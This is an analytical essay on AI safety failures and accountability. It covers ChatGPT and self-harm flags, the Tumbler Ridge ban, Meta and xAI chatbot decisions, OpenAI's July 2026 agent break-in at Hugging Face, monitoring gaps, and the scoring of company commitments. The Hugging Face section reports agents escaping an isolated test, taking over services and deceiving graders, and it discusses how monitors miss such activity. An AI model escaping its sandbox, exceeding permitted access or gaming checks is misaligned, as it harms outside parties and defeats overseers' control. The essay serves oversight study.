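According to the complaint by Adam's parents, as summarised by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (also reported in Fortune, 2025). In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents describe a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent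 them to a human reviewer, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

These are allegations, although it should be possible to check the numbers against OpenAI's records. The figure of 1,275 counts mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's replies, so it could include replies urging Adam to call a suicide hotline. The confidence scores are more informative, because a company that acted only on near-certain flags would still have had 23 of them about one teenager. Adding up the weaker flags over several months would have given it a much stronger reason to act than any single message did.

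Detection also failed once. Adam's parents say that an image he uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, according to Courthouse News. A better procedure for handling flags could not have caught that image, because the system didn't flag it, but it could have drawn attention to his account long before.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This is compatible with much of the account given by his parents, who allege that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT's training had some effect, so the safeguards weren't entirely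 inactive. But someone who has ignored the same advice dozens of times probably needs a different response, and OpenAI's count doesn't show that ChatGPT had one.

OpenAI's policy at the time was to flag users who threatened other people but not to refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

### The account banned before Tumbler Ridge

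On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed two members of her family and then six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly for the company's failure to alert the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. OpenAI said it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a report to the police, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, gave the same reason in a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon. The company also discovered that the shooter had opened a second account, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

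Families and survivors allege that an automated system flagged the account for gun violence and attack planning, that a safety team recommended giving the chat logs to the police, and that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team. In September, new plaintiffs also alleged that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, was responsible for the decision and that the company had put its reputation first. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the company denies the claims. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Kwon also rejected the claim that the people who make these decisions don't put safety first. His quoted remarks don't address whether a safety team had recommended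 telling the police.

In both versions of events, the safeguard partly worked, since OpenAI noticed the account and closed it. The company's follow-up was inadequate. Reasonable people can disagree about when a company should report a customer to the police, but it is hard to defend a ban that a person suspected of planning violence can get around by opening another account.

The alleged motive also differs from competitive pressure, because a company might fear the publicity of a police report even if it had no rivals. To show competitive pressure, the plaintiffs would need evidence that OpenAI expected to lose users to companies that didn't report them to the police.

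### Why a good detector produces so many false alarms

The rarity of dangerous conversations is one serious argument for caution. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so the estimate implies about 560,000 people a week.

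Suppose OpenAI screened every user with a classifier that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, but they would be good for such a difficult judgement. The classifier would correctly flag 504,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million of the other 799 million users, so only about one flag in 17 would be correct. The table compares this with two ways of improving the result.

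| Screening method | Correct flags per week | False flags per week | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One check, 1% false alarms | 504,000 | 8.0 million | 6% |
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 504,000 | 0.8 million | 39% |
| Two independent checks, each with 1% false alarms | 454,000 | 80,000 | 85% |

The last row is too optimistic, because two checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both might mistake a novelist's draft for a delusion. OpenAI's research classifiers were instructed to disregard fiction for this reason. The first row may be too pessimistic. If OpenAI's own detector wrongly flagged 1% of users and the company did not correct for the errors, it would have counted at least 1% as showing signs, about 14 times its published figure. So OpenAI either corrected for the errors or has a detector that wrongly flags far fewer users.

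Whether 8 million false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does with a flag. A gentler reply does little harm if the flag is wrong. ChatGPT could flatter the user less, question a grand claim or suggest a break, and a healthy person would hardly notice. Even in the worst row of the table, the false alarms don't rule out gentler replies.

Suggesting a new chat is slightly more annoying, particularly if the user is in the middle of a long project, but still reasonable. Adler recommended such nudges, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long conversations. Forcing the user into a new chat based on a single flag would be harder to justify.

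Having people review every flag is impractical if the system uses only one check. At ten minutes per flag, OpenAI would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people with nothing wrong. With two checks, it would need about 2,200, which a large company could afford. It could reduce the number further by reviewing only users flagged repeatedly.

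Calling the police automatically is not a viable safeguard, because even the most accurate method in the table would mistakenly send them to 80,000 people a week. Sending police to someone who really is at risk can also get that person killed. In April 2025, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder, told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. His father called the police after an altercation that day, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation, and officers shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

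This arithmetic applies to a first flag on an unknown user, so it is a much weaker excuse in the individual cases. Adam Raine's account had allegedly collected hundreds of flags, and Brooks had written to OpenAI himself. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs say that trained staff had reviewed the account and asked for a referral to the police. OpenAI could reasonably bar software from calling the police while still allowing a trained reviewer to do so.

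### What OpenAI has changed

In August 2025, OpenAI said its new GPT-5 model was significantly less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Earlier that year it had withdrawn an especially flattering update to GPT-4o. It also added reminders to take breaks, directed more users to professional help and said it had hired a forensic psychiatrist. Landymore considered these steps the bare minimum. He doubted that OpenAI had made the chatbot less sycophantic, and wrote that the company had then made it sycophantic again.

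In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had reduced replies that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement if the measurement is sound, but OpenAI both defined the desired behaviour and measured it. Raicu notes that Adler had warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A percentage reduction also does not show how many bad replies remain. If half of ChatGPT's replies in these conversations had been poor, an 80% reduction would still leave one in ten. And better replies don't necessarily mean that fewer people come to harm.

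Outside testing can help with some of this. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audits how different models respond to disordered and conspiratorial thinking, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. It compares the ordinary chat interface with the API that software developers use, because most tests skip the interface the public uses. The test conversations are still very short compared with Brooks's, which ran to a million words.

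After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects banned users who return, according to Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*. It also said it was looking for patterns within long conversations and across several conversations, which would address the weakness of handling Adam Raine's messages one at a time. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many returning users it now catches. British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI, alleges that the company has not meaningfully engaged with officials on safety since the shooting.

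### Parental controls at Meta

The allegations against Meta concern a protection its leaders chose not to offer. In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, made public internal Meta messages that his office had obtained for a lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported that, according to these documents, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions.

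One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the feature off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Zuckerberg allegedly rejected the idea. According to a February 2024 summary, he wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams did, in the name of "choice and non-censorship".

The documents are stronger evidence than an unsupported claim in a lawsuit, but the state chose which ones to present. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so they show what employees understood him to want. According to Storyboard18, the February summary also recorded that he supported blocking sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied the state's claims.

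A jury later found that Meta had violated consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The verdict concerned Meta's platform, so it doesn't by itself confirm the account of the chatbot decisions. While the court considered remedies, Meta said it had launched 13 safety measures over the previous year and argued that the state's demands infringed on parental rights, according to Fortune (2026). The parental rights argument is in tension with the allegation that Meta's chief executive had opposed giving parents a switch.

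An off switch is technically simple, and parents know such controls from phones and games consoles. But the disclosed messages show that staff asked for one, not that Meta had built one and left it unused. The messages attribute the decision to Zuckerberg's views on choice and censorship. They may not give the full explanation, but unlike OpenAI's watermark survey, they aren't direct evidence of competitive pressure.

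### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can generate images and post them publicly on his social network, X. Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, it generated around 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent, including about 23,000 that probably depicted minors, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated and not an official view, so the totals are best treated as rough estimates.

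In the first days, many people mistook a message from Grok, which called an image of two young girls "a failure in safeguards", for an apology from xAI. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written the message at a user's request while xAI itself stayed silent. Like ChatGPT's claim to have reported itself to OpenAI, the message does not count as a company admission.

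xAI did have a rule against child sexual abuse material and, reportedly, warnings from its own people. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that the company embraced sexualised material as part of a push for growth and ignored internal warnings. What it lacked was an effective block on sexualised images of real people, including children. It imposed restrictions only after the public outcry. The speed of that change suggests that some limits were available from the start, since a company can always narrow who may use an image tool or for what. It doesn't show that xAI had a finished filter and had left it off.

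If Siddiqui and colleagues are right about the motive, xAI saw looser rules as a way to win users. That incentive differs from competitive pressure, though it may well create such pressure at other companies.

Gannon, who heads the Australian branch of an international child-protection organisation, wrote in *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* that xAI's chatbot had "crossed a line" and that regulators might have to set firmer limits if the industry didn't learn from it. xAI later said that new safeguards blocked explicit deepfakes made without consent. But months after a pledge by the company, reporters found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI and X did not answer the reporters' questions, but the images disappeared soon afterwards.

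## Monitoring that covered products but not internal tests

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company already had monitors to detect unauthorized actions by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI ran these monitors on most coding-agent use by its staff and on many training runs, but not on the security tests in which the break-in began. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the guardrails on the company's commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is the clearest case of a company admitting that it used a safety tool in one place but not in another.

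The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in the misconduct. These tests needed a monitor more than most of the places that had one, because they combined previously unsolved tasks, very persistent agents and fewer safeguards than usual.

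### What OpenAI knew and decided

OpenAI did have ordinary security monitoring in its research systems, and staff also noticed problems themselves. The company's two August accounts give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of this activity |
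| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
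| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not detected that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

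OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. It had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. That is a reasonable defence of the first escape but a poor defence of the decision to resume testing in July, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents exceed their limits in May and June.

The people who investigated the June alert had worked out that the agents were exchanging messages. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand how much this mattered, so they treated the problem as a damaged service to repair. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* leads with the failure to raise alarms in May. The June failure looks worse, because an automated alert had reached the right kind of staff and they let the test continue.

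### Blocking a model and watching it

OpenAI had a good reason to switch some safeguards off. When it tests the limits of a model's abilities, it leaves out the classifiers that block hacking in its products, because they would make the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, but a classifier blocks 50 of those 60. The model would score 10 and look fairly harmless, but anyone who got around the classifier could use the model to solve all 60.

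This reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads what the agents do and alerts a person, because the model in the example would still score 60. If someone stopped a run after an alert, OpenAI would lose part of one measurement, but a run in which an agent is attacking another company isn't a valid measurement anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections.

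Monitoring could still distort a test if the model behaved better because it knew about the monitoring. Similarly, in training, a model that earns less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has observed this effect, so it does not change a model's reward when a monitor flags it, and it runs the monitors separately from training. A capability test is meant to measure a model, not train it, so the risk of teaching the model to hide its reasoning should be even smaller.

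As a product safeguard, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, gives the model standing instructions to stay within the task and avoid harm. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the Codex setup cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI had some reason to leave these instructions out of the test, since a more cautious model might give up on tasks it could solve. But it could have run the test with and without them and compared the scores.

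Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. Auto-review can block actions in the product, but in a test OpenAI could have had it record and report them without blocking any. OpenAI later ran it on several transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

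OpenAI reports that the ordinary product classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test consists of writing attacks on software. A classifier that flags hacking would presumably flag both an agent doing what OpenAI had asked and one attacking a real company. To tell them apart, a monitor needs information about the limits of the task.

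With the blocking safeguards off, OpenAI relied heavily on the isolated environment. A monitor would have been the backup in case the isolation failed.

### Replaying the incident

In October, OpenAI ran its expanded monitors on the recorded activity from July. The monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI concluded that its staff would have had time to stop the agents before they reached outside services, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

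OpenAI ran this replay itself, with monitors it had improved since the incident. In August, it wrote that it had made them better at catching this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". A good result shows that the monitors can catch a case their designers have studied, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that they can catch new ones. It also doesn't show what the monitors OpenAI had in July would have caught.

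Even an older monitor would probably have caught something if it had read the agents' reasoning and looked for unauthorised actions. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Agents that tried to deceive the software grading their work were also very explicit about it.

It is less clear when the replay starts. According to the technical report, the agents regained access to the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems. An alert half an hour after they regained access would have come about 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI's figure is "more than 30 hours", which suggests that the replay counts from a later event. If so, the agents had already been online for some time when the alert would have arrived, though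 OpenAI would still have had more than a day to act.

The replay also assumes that staff would have acted on the warning. On 27 June they received one and let the test continue. On 19 July hours passed between the alert and the shutdown, and in that time the agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A faster monitor would not have helped much under the rules then in place.

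OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alerts, which may matter as much as the monitors. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June test, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, would now be paused unless somebody could explain the alert. In October, OpenAI was still working on an automatic pause for when nobody dismisses a critical alert in time. In November, it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page.

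A real case in September is better evidence than the replay. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning and strengthened the isolation.

This was a new event, so OpenAI could not have tuned the monitors to its details. But OpenAI had improved them to catch this kind of behaviour, and it chose to publish the case. Any escapes the monitors missed would not appear in the record. Diario TI notes that the company's October post gave no detection rates, so the public knows of one success but not how many escapes, if any, went undetected. Eighteen minutes was also quick enough only because no serious damage had been done by then, although the isolation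 had already failed. The July agents took days to get into Hugging Face, but a more capable model might need much less time.

### Why the coverage was partial

OpenAI has not fully explained why it left the monitors off these tests. Its most direct statement is that it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents "rather than research workloads". That doesn't explain why the company didn't extend the monitors when its tests became more dangerous. Four explanations are plausible.

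Computing cost may have been one reason OpenAI left internal tests out of its monitoring, although the company does not say so and was already paying to monitor many training runs. Having one model read the reasoning of thousands of others is expensive. After the incident, Altman said in an interview quoted by Zvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

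A cheap version was also available. Suppose the small classifiers in OpenAI's present layered system missed everything, so that the larger model behind them read only its random 5% sample, and the system sampled each act of misconduct separately. The chance that the larger model would read at least one of n acts is

1 − 0.95^n

A 5% random sample has a 5% chance of including any single act, but about a 90% chance of including at least one of 45 acts. The July misconduct involved many agents over several days, so even a small random sample would almost certainly have included some of it. The reviewing model would still have had to recognise the misconduct. OpenAI now skips the initial screening for its most advanced training runs and internal Codex use and sends everything to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

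False alarms are a particular problem in a hacking test, where the assigned work looks like an attack. OpenAI's newer system has an investigating agent that checks the purpose of a test and reconstructs what happened before it calls a person. The documents show that false alarms limit how OpenAI uses its alerts today, but not that they were why the monitors were off in July. However, on-call staff may have let the June test continue partly because suspicious activity is normal in such a test, which would be an understandable mistake.

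Unclear ownership between teams is the best-supported explanation for the slow response. One team saw the activity in May, on-call staff investigated an alert in June, and different leaders made decisions in July without understanding what the others had found. OpenAI wrote that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It promised to specify which teams must take part in a response, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that these responsibilities had been unclear. This is only indirect evidence about why the monitors were missing, since nobody has said which team should have installed them.

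OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. That looks too quick, especially since it didn't yet understand what the agents had been doing, but OpenAI may have thought it had fixed the problem. The case for competitive pressure is weak, because neither August account mentions a release deadline or a rival as a reason for restarting, and the main model was not meant for sale. OpenAI did say that its later security work came at significant cost and delayed its research, so it had something to lose by taking more care.

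Judged by the five conditions for an unused tool, the monitors existed and suited the risk, and OpenAI admits that it did not apply them. The company could evidently bear the burden of monitoring, because by late August it required monitoring in all such internal tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It remains unclear how well the July version worked, because the published results for the incident come from later monitors.

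### Coverage before and after

Outside testing suggests that even the monitoring OpenAI had before the incident was less complete than it believed. The company had said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic lay outside monitoring, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, then spent three weeks testing the monitors as they stood until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The 0.1% figure counts only traffic without a monitor and leaves out monitored traffic that may have gone unreviewed, so a company that relies on it alone can easily overestimate its coverage.

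METR and Redwood described their work as a pilot. OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential, and the testers did not assess the expanded system.

OpenAI now says it monitors all training runs and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal Codex use. The Tribune reports that it monitors most workloads for other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The research model behind the July break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would probably belong to this second group. The August rule requires OpenAI to monitor tests of such a model whenever the model uses tools, but the "most workloads" it was monitoring by October may not have included every such test.

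OpenAI also applies a version of the system when customers use tools with models that cross its critical threshold for cybersecurity. That version can pause a conversation, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI had not finished fixing the weaknesses that the outside testers had found, and false alarms still kept it from running urgent alerts around the clock everywhere.

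## How outsiders score whether promises are kept

OpenAI's missing monitors were a safety failure, but they broke a promise only if the company had promised to monitor its internal tests. Outsiders can settle that kind of question only if the promise is clear enough. A promise can be checked if its text answers four questions:

1. What will the company do?
2. By when?
3. To whom does it owe an account?
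4. What could an outsider observe that would show it had failed?

All four questions can be answered for the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. The companies made it to two governments, the deadline was early 2025, and a missing document would show failure. Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly grading of AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

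### A precise promise and a vague one

Most of the White House commitments are harder to check. The table applies the four questions to two of them. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and a trust and safety team handles abuse of a company's products.

| Question | Bug bounties | Trust and safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| What will the company do? | Set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses, or add AI systems to its existing bug bounty | "Commit generally to empowering" these teams |
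| By when? | Immediately, with no date for completion | Immediately, with no date for completion |
| To whom? | The White House, in public | The White House, in public |
| What would show failure? | The company has no such scheme, or the rules leave out its AI systems | Nothing definite |

Anyone can read the rules of a bug bounty. Apple had extended its bounty to the cloud system that runs its AI, but not to the AI itself, so Wang and colleagues gave the company no credit. That looks like a breach, but even this fairly precise promise leaves some room for argument, because Apple could reply that it applied only to "systems within scope", meaning unusually powerful new models.

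To score the promise about trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues had to write their own test. A company passed if it named such a team and showed that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. It would be unfair to call that a breach, because the White House text doesn't specify how much authority is enough or require a team by that name.

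A company can also satisfy part of a vague promise while doing something that works against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave credit for any adequate step, even if other conduct contradicted it.

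The officials who received these promises have also left office. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments remained in place.

### How Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies

The researchers wrote 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, each using words from the White House text. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. The researchers scored 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions, and gave a company one point for each indicator it met. They accepted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so they excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

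Two of the four researchers scored every case independently, and all four discussed the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. If each had awarded points at random in about 53% of the cases, they would have agreed about half the time, so their actual agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments. Readers can still check the final scores, because the researchers published the reason for each one.

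OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others.

Different averages appear in different places for the paper by Wang and colleagues. In the conference proceedings, the results section gives 53.3% and the abstract gives 54%, while the abstract on the publisher's page gives 52%. The results section is right, because the individual scores add up to 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%.

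The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The results section gives 22.9% for the same commitment. The difference comes from how Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir didn't develop frontier models, so their tables give it all three points by default. The 17% figure counts it as zero, which is better because Palantir hadn't shown that it protected anything.

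Default points raise the overall average too. Eight companies got all four points for watermarking and records of origin because their main models produced neither sound nor images. Without those 32 points and Palantir's three, the companies earned 221 of the remaining 445 points, just under 50%. The change to the average is modest, but it is larger for some companies, such as Nvidia, which falls from 50% to 42%.

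Dividing the text into indicators also made the scoring of one promise stricter than the promise itself. The White House text lets a company either set up a new bounty or add AI to an existing one, but the researchers made each option a separate point. Five companies, including Google and Meta, therefore got half marks for doing one of the two, which is all the text requires. If either option earned full marks, eight of the 16 companies would get them, and the average for this commitment would rise from 34.4% to 50%.

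How the commitments are weighted has a smaller effect. Public reporting has seven indicators and model weight security has three, so a company gains more from thorough reports than from thorough security. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the overall average drops to 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic remain the top two.

### One score worked through: Google and its model weights

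Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The White House commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Wang and colleagues scored Google's protection of them with three indicators:

| Indicator | Google's score | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Keeps the weights in a suitably secure environment | 0 | The researchers found no information about the security of Gemini's weights |
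| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 0 | They found no clear sign that Google applied one to Gemini |
| Limits access to people whose job requires it | 1 | Google described access controls that let in only necessary personnel |
| Total | 1 of 3 (33%) | |

Google got the two zeros because the researchers found no public statement that it protected its models against disloyal insiders. It runs one of the world's largest computing networks and very probably has a programme against such insiders, so the zeros don't mean that it left Gemini's weights unprotected.

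Google's one point for weight security looks generous. The researchers' criteria require the controls to apply specifically to model weights, but their published reason for giving Google the point doesn't mention weights. They refused Anthropic the same point because its policy didn't say that its access controls covered the weights. They also refused it to Inflection, which restricted access to data and code. Without the point, Google would have scored zero for weight security and tied with Microsoft for third place overall, and the average for that commitment would have fallen to about 15%.

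Meta's score of zero is also hard to interpret because the researchers based it on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had already released publicly. Scoring how well Meta guards those weights makes little sense, though the company also had unreleased models to protect.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scores measure what companies disclose, so a high score can be as misleading as a zero. A company could publish a detailed page about all three protections for its model weights, enforce none of them, and still score three out of three until someone found out, and even then a press report wouldn't count.

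OpenAI got full marks for its red-teaming commitment, mainly because of the safety report for its o1 model. The Washington Post's account of rushed tests of GPT-4o in the same year couldn't affect the score, both because the scoring excludes press reports and because the account concerned a different model.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, but they give three reasons for their method. First, the commitments were public and prominent, and the companies had said they supported transparency. Second, a company can raise its score by publishing more. Third, secrecy about security can't explain every score of zero, because at least one company had met each of the three indicators for protecting model weights.

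The last argument is convincing, but it shows only that other companies could have disclosed more. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and it's hard to see how knowing this would help a thief, so other companies could safely have disclosed the same. The zeros are therefore good evidence of poor disclosure but only weak evidence of poor security.

Companies could also earn two of the 30 points just by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, because the researchers accepted that its members share information about risks. The forum's six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The two points for membership account for at most seven percentage points of that 34-point gap. The rest may be because members behave better, or because large AI companies have more staff to write reports.

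The researchers suggest that companies making such promises should publish a report six months later on what they did about each one. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments. Such a page makes false claims easier to catch, but somebody still has to check whether the actions took place.

METR and Redwood Research did that kind of checking when they tested OpenAI's monitors, and found possible gaps they could not have found from public documents.

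### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a broader method. For its Summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included the companies' own publications, their answers to a questionnaire, and news articles. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

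| Company | White House score, Wang and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Grade for safety framework, same index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) | B− |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google (index: Google DeepMind) | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) | C− |
| Z.ai | Not scored | 0.88 (D−) | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | 0.87 (D−) | D− |
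| xAI | Not scored | 0.65 (F) | D |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.33 (F) | F |

Under this method, a lawsuit, a dangerous release or a poor response to an incident can lower a company's grade. In the risk assessment area, companies get credit for tests they have carried out but not for plans. However, outsiders can't reproduce the result, because the experts decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence matters and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

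It's therefore impossible to say how firm the ranking is. Suppose the seven experts disagreed about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is an invented but plausible figure. The standard error of the average gap would be

0.7 / √7 ≈ 0.26

Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so a different panel might well have ranked OpenAI first. Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta would be much less likely to reverse with a different panel.

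Most of the index isn't about promises, and some of it relates only loosely to safety practice. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

Safety frameworks are the area most relevant to promises. The experts graded how well each company identifies, measures and deals with risks, and how well it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−. Reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear statements of who makes decisions. xAI got a D for its framework and an F overall, partly because none of its procedures linked crossing a threshold to a decision about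 release. A company with such a framework can release a model that exceeds the company's own limit without breaking a promise.

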